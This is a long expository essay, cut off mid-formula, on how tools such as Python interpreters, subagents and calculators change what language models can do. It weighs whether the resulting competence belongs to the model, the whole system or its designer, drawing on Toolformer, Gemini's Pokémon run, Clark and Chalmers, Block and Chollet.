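The 97.9% figure was obtained with a rule that favoured tool calls. A model normally writes its most probable next token, but Toolformer started a call whenever the token that opens one was among the ten most probable. This raised the share of items with a call from 40.3% to 98.1% on a set of incomplete factual statements, and from 8.5% to 100% on a set of web questions. Under the normal rule, the model tended to call tools on items that it would otherwise have got wrong. The new rule removed most of this selectivity but still raised the score, because unnecessary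 calls did less harm than missed ones.

Toolformer could not feed one tool's output into another, and its decisions about whether to call a tool were often sensitive to the exact wording of the input. A Python interpreter removes the first limit, because a model can write a program for each task that passes one function's output to another. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote its own tools while playing the unfamiliar games of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. A designer still has to supply the interpreter, but doesn't have to know what the task will be.

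### What a tool adds in principle

A tool can make a model more accurate, and it can also let the model solve problems it couldn't otherwise solve. Lin and Xu (2025) give two proofs of this in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, partly in response to earlier work arguing that reinforcement learning only makes a model's existing solutions more likely and can't add new ones.

The first proof imagines a box that returns a random string of *m* bits for each input, and always the same string for the same input. A model that can consult the box gets the string by asking. A model without it has to guess, so its probability of producing a given correct solution *y* is

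$$q(y) = p(y) \times 2^{-m},$$

where *p*(*y*) is the probability for the same model with the box. For a string of 20 bits, that is about a million times lower. If one counts a solution as within a model's reach only when its probability exceeds some small threshold, the box puts new solutions within reach. And the model with the box loses nothing, according to Lin and Xu, since it can always choose not to ask.

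That last step shows only that the model with the box could still produce each of its old solutions. Their probabilities may have fallen below the threshold, since a model that has learned to use Python may seldom work through by hand a problem it used to solve that way.

The random box is also an unusual tool because no amount of reasoning can replace it, whereas a model with enough tokens could in principle carry out any ordinary program step by step. The second proof therefore limits the number of tokens. A Python loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write, but writing out the checks takes at least one token per number. So for any limit, some problems, such as the Tower of Hanoi with enough disks, are too large to write out but still easy to state as a program.

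This proof depends on several assumptions:

- The underlying model is the same with the tool and without it.
- The tool returns a definite result for each call. (An appendix argues informally that noisy tools such as search engines would do as well.)
- The work takes more text as the problem grows, while the program stays about the same length.
- The limit covers tokens only, including whatever the tool prints, and ignores the time the program takes to run.
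- The model has some chance of writing the right program, however small.

Two examples show why the fourth assumption matters. A five-line program that tries every combination of 100 switches fits within any token limit but wouldn't finish in the lifetime of the universe. The 32,767 moves for 15 disks would take roughly 330,000 tokens if the harness printed them all back to the model, so the program saves no tokens unless the moves go into a file. A model that writes the right program once in a billion attempts satisfies the last assumption, so the theorem sets a limit on what is possible but not on how often it happens. Of the five steps, the proof assumes that noticing, choosing and stating can succeed, and it shows what a system gains when they do.

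Lin and Xu also trained Qwen3-8B to use Python on 10,000 mathematics problems and compared it with a text-only Qwen3-8B. They gave each model up to 256 attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. On 512 very hard competition problems, the results were:

| Attempts per problem | With Python | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.3% | 35.9% |
| 16 | 72.3% | 55.7% |
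| 256 | 82.0% | 68.4% |

The text-only model hardly caught up as the number of attempts increased, which suggests that Python did more than make the model more reliable. The extra training is a possible but weak alternative explanation, because earlier studies found that reinforcement learning without tools tends to lower scores at such high numbers of attempts. With 256 attempts, 15.4% of all the problems were solved only by the model with Python, and 1.8% only by the text-only model. The 1.8% may be due to chance, but such losses would also be expected if training had somewhat changed the model itself.

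Python gave an advantage of about nine points even on abstract problems that don't need much computation. In one published example, the task was to find all pairs of whole numbers up to 100 for which a certain polygon fits inside a circle. The model derived an equation that such a polygon must satisfy, then wrote a loop to test all 10,000 pairs. The loop is trivial, and nearly all of the mathematics went into putting the problem in a form that a loop could solve.

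More tool calls don't necessarily improve accuracy, however. Lin and Xu first tried adding a reward for early use of Python, which made training unstable. They then kept the original reward and gave correct answers more weight in training if they used code earlier. The model went from 1.3 to 3.3 rounds of code per problem, but its accuracy on a school competition did not measurably change.

### A copy of the model as the tool

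A subprocess can also be another copy of the same model. In March 2025, Joel Zhang, an independent developer, began live-streaming Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Pokémon Blue, a Game Boy adventure full of mazes and puzzles. Gemini finished the game on May 2, after 813 hours. Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), describes the harness.

Gemini could call on two special-purpose agents: a pathfinder, which planned routes across the map, and a boulder puzzle strategist, which solved puzzles in which the player pushes boulders onto switches. Both agents were Gemini 2.5 Pro with different prompts. The pathfinder was therefore a language model rather than an ordinary route-finding program. Its prompt had it simulate a route-finding algorithm in text, without naming one, and check the route against the map. It found routes of up to 150 actions this way. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model,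 could not plan comparably long routes and often missed simpler ones.

The ability to solve the mazes came from the model. Routing gave it a fresh context and a single problem, which seems to have helped a lot. Gemini tended to get stuck in mazes where the exit looked close but reaching it took a long detour. When the pathfinder had to plan the whole route at once, it solved one of these mazes on its first attempt.

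The boulder agent is a harder case. Zhang added it during the first run, after Gemini had solved two of the four boulder puzzles in one dungeon and was making slow progress on the others. Benchmark-specific fixes come about in this way, when a person watches a system struggle with one kind of puzzle and builds something for it. But the agent's prompt described how boulders move and how to check a solution, without giving the solutions, and Gemini had written most of the text of both prompts. The agent also transferred at least as far as another, more complicated dungeon, where it solved the boulder puzzles during the second run.

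Gemini read the Game Boy's screen poorly, so the harness also took information from the game's memory and gave it to the model as text. It kept a map of every square Gemini had explored. When Zhang removed the pictures for part of the game, Gemini played about as well as before. Its success therefore provides evidence about planning and persistence, but almost none about vision.

A second run, with the harness now fixed, took 406.5 hours, half as long as the first. It used a newer version of Gemini and a changed prompt, so the time saved isn't a measure of how much the agents contributed.

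Gemini did not always call the pathfinder, even when a good one was available. When its Pokémon were close to defeat, it repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it had to heal them or escape, and it stopped using the pathfinder for long stretches. Google's report calls this state "panic" and notes that viewers of the stream learned to recognise it. A better pathfinder would not have prevented this failure, because Gemini failed at the first step, deciding to call the tool.

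The systems described so far divide the decisions quite differently:

| System | Who provides the procedure | Who decides to use it | Who states the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule in a harness | Designer | Designer | Designer |
| MRKL calculator | Designer | Trained router | Trained router |
| Toolformer | Designer | Model, with a push from the designers | Model |
| Pokémon boulder agent | Designer and model | Model | Model |
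| Python interpreter | Model | Model | Model |

A success in the bottom row requires more of the model than one in the top row, but this doesn't determine who deserves the credit.

### When a better model is worse with a tool

Newer models are not always better at these steps. The programmer Armin Ronacher found an example in July 2026 while working on Pi, a small coding harness that Mario Zechner created and described in *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent* (2025). To change a file in Pi, the model calls an edit tool with a list of replacements, each with one field for the old text and one for the new.

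Ronacher (2026) reports in *Better Models* that Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes added nonexistent fields, such as "requireUnique", "matchCase" or "oldText2", to tool calls. Pi rejects such a call and asks the model to try again. None of the older Claude models did this. In the rejected calls that Ronacher inspected, the models had written exactly the right replacement text but put it in a malformed call.

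A simple request to edit a file never triggered the failure. Ronacher could reproduce it only with another user's saved sessions, in which the model had already read files and diagnosed a problem. In one of these sessions, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the session halved that rate. Using Anthropic's strict mode, which appears to block any token that would break the tool's format, eliminated the failures.

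His explanation is that Anthropic now trains its models in Claude Code, its own coding harness, or in something very like it. Claude Code's edit tool takes one replacement at a time and has an optional extra field. A model used to that tool might invent an extra field when it makes edits in Pi's format, which has no place for one. Claude Code also accepts several alternative names for its fields and silently discards fields it doesn't recognise. If Anthropic trains models with this software, a slightly malformed call still works and earns the reward, so training doesn't discourage the habit.

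This is a hypothesis, as Ronacher says. It fits the details well, especially the variety of invented names, and it explains why older models could handle a format that newer ones can't. But he inferred Claude Code's behaviour from its compressed code and has no access to Anthropic's training. Strict mode would suppress extra fields whatever caused them, so the fact that it fixes the problem doesn't show that his explanation is right. The effect of removing earlier reasoning suggests that something besides the edit tool's format is involved. The OpenAI models he tried did not have the problem, although Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Better Models*, points out that OpenAI has talked about training its models on its own edit tool too.

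The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model, warns that a model trained in one harness often learns to solve tasks only under that harness's conventions. The symptoms it lists include a significant rise in unreadable tool calls when the call format changes.

Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) come closest to an experiment in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They split a harness into five parts, such as the system prompt and the tool interface, and wrote three versions of each, giving 243 possible harnesses. They trained one copy of a small Qwen model in a single harness and another in 18 harnesses, chosen so that every pairing of versions from two different parts occurred equally often. They then tested both copies in harnesses not used in training, including Claude Code.

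In Claude Code, the untrained model averaged 24.5% over three benchmarks. Training in one harness raised this to 28.6%, and training in 18 raised it to 37.2%. Across models and training methods, training in one harness improved the Claude Code score in ten of twelve comparisons and lowered it slightly in the other two.

This makes Ronacher's explanation more plausible but doesn't confirm it. Gains from a single harness mostly carry over, though not fully, and outright losses were rare and small. That is compatible with what he saw, since Opus 4.8 had not become worse at working out edits, only at putting them in Pi's format. Testing the explanation on Claude itself would require training two copies, one with forgiving software and one with strict software, which only Anthropic could do.

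If the explanation is right, a company's benchmark score in its own harness partly measures how well the model fits that harness. Researchers find this fit hard to separate from ability. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) acknowledges that its measurements can't distinguish better problem-solving from adaptation to a particular interface. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026), a small model and its tools changed together during training. Removing the tools afterwards lowered the model's score by up to 7.7 percentage points, but the model kept its gains from written advice about repair strategies after that advice was removed.

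Builders of independent harnesses can turn on strict mode, but Anthropic limits how complex a tool's format can be in that mode. Willison asks whether they should instead include several edit tools and give each model the one it knows best. They could also separate code editing from the main model's work. *SWE-Edit* (Zhang, 2026) did this, which raised the share of SWE-bench Verified problems solved by 2.1 percentage points and cut the cost by 17.9%. Training a small model to choose between replacing a passage and rewriting the whole file raised its edit success rate by 12.5 percentage points.

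## Whether the competence belongs to the model, the system or the designer

A model's results depend on its harness, as the malformed edit calls in Pi showed, so a score always describes the two together. People usually want to credit something more specific. Two people can agree on exactly how a chatbot used a calculator to get an answer and still disagree about whose success it was. One may insist that the calculator did the work, and the other that the chatbot can do arithmetic.

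### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished what speakers know about their language from what they say. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies the distinction to machines. Competence is the underlying knowledge that explains a capacity, and performance is what a system does when someone prompts it to use that knowledge. A native English speaker who once says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim", whereas an English speaker who can't follow a conversation in Mandarin lacks the underlying knowledge.

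Psychologists distinguish a lack of competence from a failure to show it by removing a suspected obstacle and testing again. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but poor control of their hands could explain that. When researchers only had them watch, the babies stared longer at objects that floated without support than at objects resting on a surface, so they did expect things to fall. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the competence.

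The same method works on machines. Some image classifiers gave meaningless patterns labels such as "crossword puzzle", which no person would do unprompted, but the classifiers had to pick from a fixed list. When Firestone and a colleague made people choose from such labels too, the people agreed with the machines more often than chance. In another experiment, nine image networks did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. Firestone found no comparable obstacle to explain this result, and concludes that the difference from human vision is deep.

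A tool may remove an obstacle, as the watching test did for the babies, or it may supply the ability that the test was supposed to measure. A calculator removes an obstacle in a physics exam, but in an arithmetic exam it supplies the ability being tested.

### What it takes to have a capability

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, turn the distinction into a definition, which is roughly that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". They illustrate this with Kevin, an imaginary man who seems able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. One right answer could be luck, so he has to be reliable. A wrong answer in bad light doesn't show that he lacks the ability. A long run of right answers proves little if he has memorised these particular vases, or if he calls the most battered ones forgeries and happens to be right.

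An output counts as an attempt at a task if aiming at that task best explains the output, so "trying" doesn't assume that a model has intentions. Harding and Sharadin suggest checking this by changing the question. If a model is adding when it answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?", its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model that answers 57 because the user told it to give that answer to every question would fail the check.

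Under the full definition, a model can do a task if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds whenever it tries. The model is only the mathematical function with its trained parameters. Everything else is a background condition, including the prompt, the tokeniser, the procedure for choosing each token and any outside software that runs code the model writes.

By this test, the Gemini models that found three r's in "strawberrry" weren't trying to count the letters in the question, since adding an r didn't change their answer. An evaluator would exclude those answers and judge the models on the rest. That makes sense for finding out what a model can do, but users still get the excluded answers. Harding and Sharadin also warn against relying on the definition when a model tries to do the task on only a narrow range of questions.

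The definition doesn't settle whether a model can count letters if it does so by writing a program. A Python interpreter is a background condition, and the definition requires only one favourable set of conditions, so the answer depends on whether the evaluator accepts a program as counting. Harding and Sharadin regard the boundary of a model as largely a matter of convention. Evaluators can treat any part of the setup that they keep fixed in all their tests as part of the model, and a sufficiently complex harness makes a new model.

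Engineers often define capability without including what explains a success. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines it as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test items. This definition is convenient for finding weaknesses to train on, but Kevin would satisfy it with memorised vases if every test used vases he had seen.

### The argument against credit

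Suppose a chatbot uses a calculator to split a restaurant bill correctly. A sceptic could argue as follows:

1. The calculator did the hard part.
2. A designer chose the calculator and arranged for the model to use it.
3. The credit for a success belongs to whatever did the hard part and to whoever arranged for it.
4. So the success shows the calculator's power and the designer's skill, and no competence of the model's.

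The claim that the tool does the hard part is often false. The hard part of the restaurant bill was working out that the non-drinker shouldn't pay for the wine, and AI21's errors all came from turning questions into calculations. The claim is much more plausible for counting the letters in a long text, where the model writes one obvious line of code and the program does the counting.

The claim that the competence belongs to the designer is true of a fixed rule that sends equations to a calculator. It is weaker when the model uses a Python interpreter, because the model writes the program.

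The third premise is too strong. People also design a model's training, so if a designer's contribution cancelled out the machine's, no machine could be competent at anything. The philosopher Ned Block answers a similar objection in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He argues that if engineers give a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, the intelligence it shows is its own, just as a person's intelligence is their own even if it is largely their parents' work. This doesn't hold if the programmers thought up the particular answer themselves. The model should therefore get less credit the more of the answer its designer had already worked out.

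### The argument from parity

The best-known argument for giving credit comes from the philosophy of mind. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) begin with the video game Tetris, in which the player fits falling shapes into gaps. A player can rotate a shape in imagination or press a button to rotate it on the screen. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a future player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. Rotating a shape in imagination is clearly thinking, and using the implant seems to be thinking too. The button does the same work as the implant but is outside the skull.

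Real players often turn a shape on the screen to find out whether it will fit. Kirsh and Maglio, whose research Clark and Chalmers cite, calculated that a quarter turn takes about 300 milliseconds with the button, including the time to select the button, and about 1,000 milliseconds in the imagination.

Clark and Chalmers generalise from this in what philosophers call the parity principle. If an outside process does something that we would readily count as thinking if it happened in the head, then it is part of the thinking. Applied to a model with a calculator, the argument runs:

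1. If the arithmetic happened inside the model, it would count as part of the model's problem-solving.
2. The calculator does the same job from outside.
3. Location by itself makes no difference.
4. So the calculator's work is part of the problem-solving.

Someone could reject the first premise by arguing that if a person had a calculator chip in their skull, the chip would do the sums, not the person. Clark and Chalmers would disagree, since they hold that whatever a plugged-in module did would be as much a part of thinking as what the brain did before. But the parity principle can't settle this, because it requires only that we treat the chip and a pocket calculator alike, and we could do that by denying that either one's sums are the person's own.

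The second premise depends on what "the same job" means. A calculator gives the same product as a model that has learned to multiply. But the calculator supplies only that product, while learning to multiply may also have taught the model something that helps with algebra or with spotting an implausible total. Toolformer's small gain with its tools blocked may be an example.

The premise about location is stronger for language models than for people, because so much of a model's ordinary work already passes through software outside it. When a model reasons step by step, other software picks each token, adds it to the text and sends the text back to the model. The result of a Python program comes back the same way. Anyone who denies the model credit for work that passes outside it would also have to deny it credit for written reasoning. A better reason to treat written reasoning and program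 results differently is that the model produced the reasoning and another program produced the result.

Even if every premise holds, the conclusion is about the model and the calculator together. Clark and Chalmers describe a "coupled system" whose competence drops if someone removes the outside part. The sceptic can accept that, having made a claim only about the model. The two sides conflict only when someone treats the system's success as proof of the model's ability, or the model's weakness as proof of the system's limits.

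### Availability and trust

Clark and Chalmers respond to the objection that a tool such as a calculator, unlike a brain, can be lost. They reply that the connection to a tool only has to be reliable, and that brains also lose abilities temporarily, during sleep or after too much to drink. Their example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When Otto wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address in his notebook and goes to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers argue that even before he looked, he believed the museum was there, just as other people believe things they aren't currently thinking about.

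They list four features that make the notebook part of Otto's mind:

- He rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He automatically accepts what it says.
- He consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, which is why it is there.

Andy Clark and David Chalmers's "The Extended Mind" leaves open whether its fourth feature, that the person consciously endorsed the information in the past, is necessary for a belief stored outside the head. In a critique of the argument, the philosopher Brie Gertler separates the claim about beliefs from the claim about processing, which concerns things like a calculator that someone always carries. Tools for AI models mostly do processing, so the fourth feature hardly applies to them, since nobody has to have accepted the answer to a sum before doing it.

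The condition of regular use does apply, and many models don't meet it. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, failed to use its calculator on most of the problems that needed it, whereas Otto consults his notebook routinely. Ease of access also varies, because a model reached through an API has only the tools a programmer gives it. Clark and Chalmers expected the internet to fail their conditions for most people, so by their standards web search is a weaker candidate than a calculator.

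Clark and Chalmers' trust condition is awkward for AI because it requires the user to accept the notebook's contents automatically, whereas a careful user of a tool checks its results. When o4-mini simulated its plan for 20 pairs in Python and rejected it, it used the output as evidence about the plan. A system that accepted every output automatically would fit Otto's case better but make more mistakes. The conditions therefore help decide how closely a tool belongs to a system, but they don't measure how well the system uses it.

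### A machine that looks up every reply

Block's paper is best known for a machine that could hold an hour's typed conversation without any intelligence. Its programmers have listed every conversation of that length in which one side's replies are sensible. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the person replies, it searches for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. To make the replies consistent, the programmers might write down what one person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would say.

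Block's machine gives a sensible reply to anything, but he compares its intelligence to a toaster's because its programmers thought of every reply in advance. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes this, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence.

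Nobody could build such a machine for ordinary English. Block considers a rough estimate of 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words and about 100 sentences in an hour, which gives

$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$$

conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, since he is attacking a claim about what the word "intelligence" means. That is a fair reply in philosophy. For someone testing AI systems, though, the size of the number is good news. It means that a system can't pass a large enough variety of unpredictable questions by lookup alone, so its behaviour does reveal something about how it works.

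A system could pass a benchmark by looking up the answers. A table of 500 questions and answers fits in a small file, and a memorised "three" for the number of r's in "strawberry" is a table with one row. Random strings are a much better test. There are 26^10, or about 141 trillion, ten-letter strings, and a question could ask for the count of any of 26 letters in each. No current model could store all those answers separately. A model might still look up which letters each token contains and add up the results, but then it would be doing part of the counting itself.

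Block also describes two cases that resemble routing more closely. A two-way radio gives sensible replies because an intelligent person is at the other end. A man called Jones appears to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, but he is only copying each one's moves against the other, so he is bound to win one game and lose the other, or draw both. Like Jones, a model that forwards every question to a stronger model and repeats the reply has shown only that it can pass on messages, even though the system as a whole answers well.

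### A person with a calculator

Now imagine a clerk who knows when to use a calculator and what to enter. Unlike Jones, the clerk has to do something different for each problem. The following figures are invented, and show the share of everyday money problems that two people solve:

| | Without a calculator | With a calculator | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 40% | 95% | 55 points |
| Beginner | 20% | 30% | 10 points |

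The calculator raises the clerk's score by 55 points, to 95, but adds only 10 points for the beginner, who mostly enters the wrong sums. The clerk's larger gain depends on both the calculator and the clerk, and there is no correct way to divide it between them. We can still measure the effect of changing one and keeping the other. Comparing the clerk with the beginner when both have calculators measures a difference between people, and comparing the clerk's scores with and without the calculator measures how much it helps that clerk.

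The clerk's competence is knowing how to turn a practical question into a calculation, and it would remain if a spreadsheet replaced the calculator. It might also help the clerk notice an absurd total if the calculator had a broken key. The argument for crediting the model is strongest in cases like this, such as the polygon problem that a model reduced to a simple loop. Toolformer is closer to the beginner, because it seems often to have entered the wrong sum.

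### A switchboard of specialists

A third imaginary system, a switchboard, falls between Block's machine and the clerk. It recognises a thousand types of question and connects each to a program that handles that type perfectly. One program counts letters, for example, and another solves river-crossing puzzles. The switchboard can't answer any other type of question.

The switchboard can count the letters in a word that nobody has ever written, because its specialist for that type of question runs a procedure instead of looking up a stored answer. If a benchmark contains only the thousand known types, the switchboard scores 100%, even on questions that the developers have never seen. Unlike the clerk, however, it can't restate an unfamiliar problem so that one of its specialists could solve it.

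The parity principle doesn't make the switchboard more general, because whether skills are inside or outside the head doesn't change which tasks they cover. If someone had all thousand programs in their head, we might well credit them with a thousand skills, but they would still be helpless at everything else. The switchboard would also do badly by François Chollet's definition of intelligence, which is based on how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

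The human mind may also be a large collection of specialists, as a defender might argue, but people can usually attempt an unfamiliar task and get better at it. The objection would be much weaker if a routing system could combine its specialists in new ways, or write a new one when none of them fitted. AI21's fallback to a general language model was a small step in that direction.

Whether the switchboard is a good product depends on the questions it gets. Suppose a general model answers 80% of questions correctly, whatever their type. The switchboard correctly answers every question of a type it knows and no others, so it is more accurate than the model if those types make up more than 80% of users' questions. A bank whose customers nearly all ask the same few things might sensibly prefer the switchboard, but a research laboratory would not.

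### Strategies unlike the human one

It would be a mistake to deny a model credit for writing a program to count ten letters just because no person would bother to. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, call this mistake mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a solution can't be general if it differs from the human one. They argue that a model that learned a general method of addition no human uses would still be competent at addition. A model that relied on a giant table of memorised sums would not be, because the table couldn't be applied to new cases. Block would also count Martians as intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently from ours, and objects only to particular processes such as lookup.

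Millière and Rathkopf also warn against assuming that a failure always shows a missing competence. One example is letter puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Language models did well on these puzzles in one study but worse in another that used a shuffled alphabet. The second team concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. The first team replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a Python interpreter. If that is right, giving the model Python removes an obstacle to testing analogy, much as pen and paper would for a person.

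The reply works only because counting isn't the ability being tested. In a test of counting, Python would be doing the counting. A model's defenders might also find an excuse for every failure. Researchers can guard against this with the method that worked with the babies and Nim, by naming the obstacle, removing it and seeing whether the failure disappears. Millière and Rathkopf would also have researchers look inside the model for the cause.

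The same standards should also apply to people and models. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) questions whether it is fair to excuse people's slips as performance errors while counting a model's slips against its competence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that tests can also be uneven because people often get instructions and practice trials that models don't.

### Capability contortions

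In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and a large team that included Gary Marcus are more suspicious of workarounds. They define AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divide this into ten abilities drawn from research on human intelligence, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, but both got zero for storing new information in long-term memory.

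*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) uses the term "capability contortions" for cases in which a system uses its strengths to make up for serious weaknesses. For example, a model that can't remember a codebase from last week may be given the whole codebase to read again, and a model that can't reliably recall facts may search for them. The paper argues that such workarounds can create a "brittle illusion of general capability". Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, similarly complains that models use long inputs and outside retrieval to "fake persistence", and doubts that a system with no lasting memory could count as generally intelligent, whatever its total score.

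Otto's notebook is this kind of workaround. Clark and Chalmers would count it as part of his memory, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues would presumably call it a contortion that hides his memory loss. The dispute is partly about words, but part of it can be tested. A notebook works well for storing addresses but is little help in learning to swim. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise argue that long inputs take a lot of computation and don't scale to tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context, and that retrieving facts from a database can't replace learning from experience.

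If they are right, the workaround should fail on long projects, so a fair test would include some. If a system with well-kept notes did as well on those projects as one with built-in memory, calling its method a contortion would come close to mechanistic chauvinism. The suspicion is a reasonable prediction about where a system will fail, but it doesn't justify ignoring what the system does successfully.

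Separate scores for memory and the other abilities show a developer what is missing, but they are harder to use for decisions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition leaves open whether it is enough for a system to succeed when someone prompts it. An employer would want to know whether someone has to be there to prompt the system.

### Credit depends on the purpose

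Most of these disagreements become easier once people say what they want to use the answer for:

| Who is asking | What they want to know | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Will it do my work? | The product as sold, on the buyer's own tasks |
| Risk assessor | What harm could it do? | The whole product, and what others could build around the model |
| Scientist | What does the model contribute? | One model with different tools, and different models with the same tools |
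| Harness developer | Does my harness help? | One model in several harnesses, on tasks the developer hasn't seen |

Harding and Sharadin allow for the buyer's point of view by distinguishing a general ability from one that holds only in a particular setting. If an auctioneer sells only vases that Kevin has memorised, Kevin can do the job, even though he has no general ability to detect forgeries. That limitation matters to the auctioneer only if new vases might arrive.

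Harding and Sharadin's example for risk is a content filter that blocks every harmful output of a certain kind. The product can't produce such outputs, but the model inside it still can. Someone assessing the product should therefore test it with the filter on, but anyone worried that thieves might copy the model has to test it without the filter and with whatever tools the thieves could add. Harding and Sharadin also point out that inexperienced programmers might be able to make malware using a model that couldn't make it alone. A weak result for the model by itself is therefore poor evidence that it is safe.

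A model's score without tools isn't a reliable measure of its own contribution, because a model that has come to depend on Python can look weaker without it than a similar model that never had it. A model's use of tools can also indicate how capable it is. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examined records of models working on benchmarks that had become so easy that scores no longer distinguished the models. In some domains, the models' reasoning and exchanges with tools still contained information about their capability, but their messages did not.

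The designer matters to the buyer too, because designers can keep adding to a harness while it is in use, as Joel Zhang did during Gemini's first Pokémon run. A company that buys a switchboard relies on someone to add a new line whenever customers start asking a new type of question. If the supplier stops adding lines, the unchanged product will answer a shrinking share of the questions.

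## What makes a capability general

Unlike the switchboard, a more general system would also handle some questions that nobody had foreseen. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which introduced the first ARC puzzles, Chollet (2019) tried to define this idea formally. Other researchers count how many tasks a system can do, or look for a single ability behind all its scores. Whether a company could reach general capability just by fixing one narrow weakness after another depends partly on which definition is used.

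### Two ways to buy skill

Chollet argues that a developer can raise a system's skill at any one task without making the system more general. One way is to build in knowledge of the task. A 1960s program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles like those in IQ tests, using a method its programmer had worked out and written into it. Chollet compares such a program to the ink and paper of a written proof, because the intelligence was the programmer's.

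The other way is to add training data. For example, a table could store game situations, each with a good move, and respond to a new situation with the move for the most similar stored one. A developer can generate as many situations as they like, so a large enough table could master any video game but would be useless for everything else.

In 2019 Chollet thought that neural networks were much like this table. One of his examples was OpenAI Five, which played a version of the video game Dota 2 with 16 characters instead of more than 100. It had practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beaten top players, but within days of its public release, players who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably. The comparison fits recent models less well, since a table of stored moves couldn't have written a search program for Sotala's sliding puzzle, as o1 did. But Chollet's point about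 skill holds whether or not neural networks resemble tables.

Skill is good evidence of intelligence in people. Anyone who plays chess well must have learned it, and a person who can learn chess can learn many other things. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 without being able to learn other things. When critics say that such a success isn't thinking, others accuse them of moving the goalposts. Chollet thinks this accusation confuses the process of building a chess program, which took general intelligence, with the program itself, which has none.

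### Tasks that the developer didn't foresee either

Machine-learning researchers usually say that a system generalises if it does well on examples it hasn't seen. Chollet calls this system-centric generalisation. He contrasts it with developer-aware generalisation, the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has encountered. The second definition in effect treats the developer as part of the system, so anything the developer knew in advance counts as preparation.

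He also distinguishes degrees of generalisation:

| Degree | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cases that leave no uncertainty | A tic-tac-toe program that checks every possibility |
| Local | New examples of a known task | A classifier that tells new photos of cats from new photos of dogs |
| Broad | Unforeseen situations in a wide domain | A robot that can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen |
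| Extreme | New tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones | A person |

A program can be reliable without being general. A correct sorting program sorts every list, but it doesn't generalise in this sense because its author dealt with all the uncertainty beforehand. The same is true of a Python program that counts letters. But a model that writes such a program for a task nobody had planned for may be generalising.

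Chollet's definition is harder to apply to language models than to ANALOGY. A language model has thousands of developers and learns from text by millions of authors, so it's often unclear whether any of them prepared it for a given task. A benchmark with many tasks doesn't solve this if developers know the tasks. Keeping some items secret helps only partly, because a new level of a familiar game mostly tests local generalisation.

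Even extreme generalisation has limits. People are good at finding short routes on a flat map, but when psychologists asked them for the longest route, they did worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb. They are also nearly helpless with shapes in four dimensions. Chollet therefore says that a system can be general only over some range of tasks, which he calls its scope. For AI, he recommends the range of tasks relevant to people, because he thinks researchers can't yet meaningfully study and measure any other.

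### The formula

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Leaving out some details, his measure is

$$\text{intelligence} = \text{average over tasks of}\left[\text{value} \times \frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}\right]$$

- **Value** is how much we care about the task.
- **Skill** is the level of performance the system reaches. In the simpler version of the measure, it is a fixed level that counts as solving the task.
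- **Generalisation difficulty** is the share of a good solution that the system couldn't get from its training examples or its built-in knowledge.
- **Priors** are the share of a good solution that the system had before training.
- **Experience** is the relevant new information that the system receives during training. If a fast learner needs 10 steps of a course and a slow learner needs 100, only the first 10 count as experience for the fast learner, even if it sits through the rest.

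The full version also averages over possible courses of training, so a system that learns the task in only some of them gets a lower result.

To measure shares of a solution, Chollet uses the lengths of computer programs. Let *S* be the shortest program that does the task well enough, *T* the shortest program that does perfectly on the training examples, and *I* the system before training. *H*(*S*) is the length of *S*, and *H*(*S* | *I*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *S* when it can use *I*. Then

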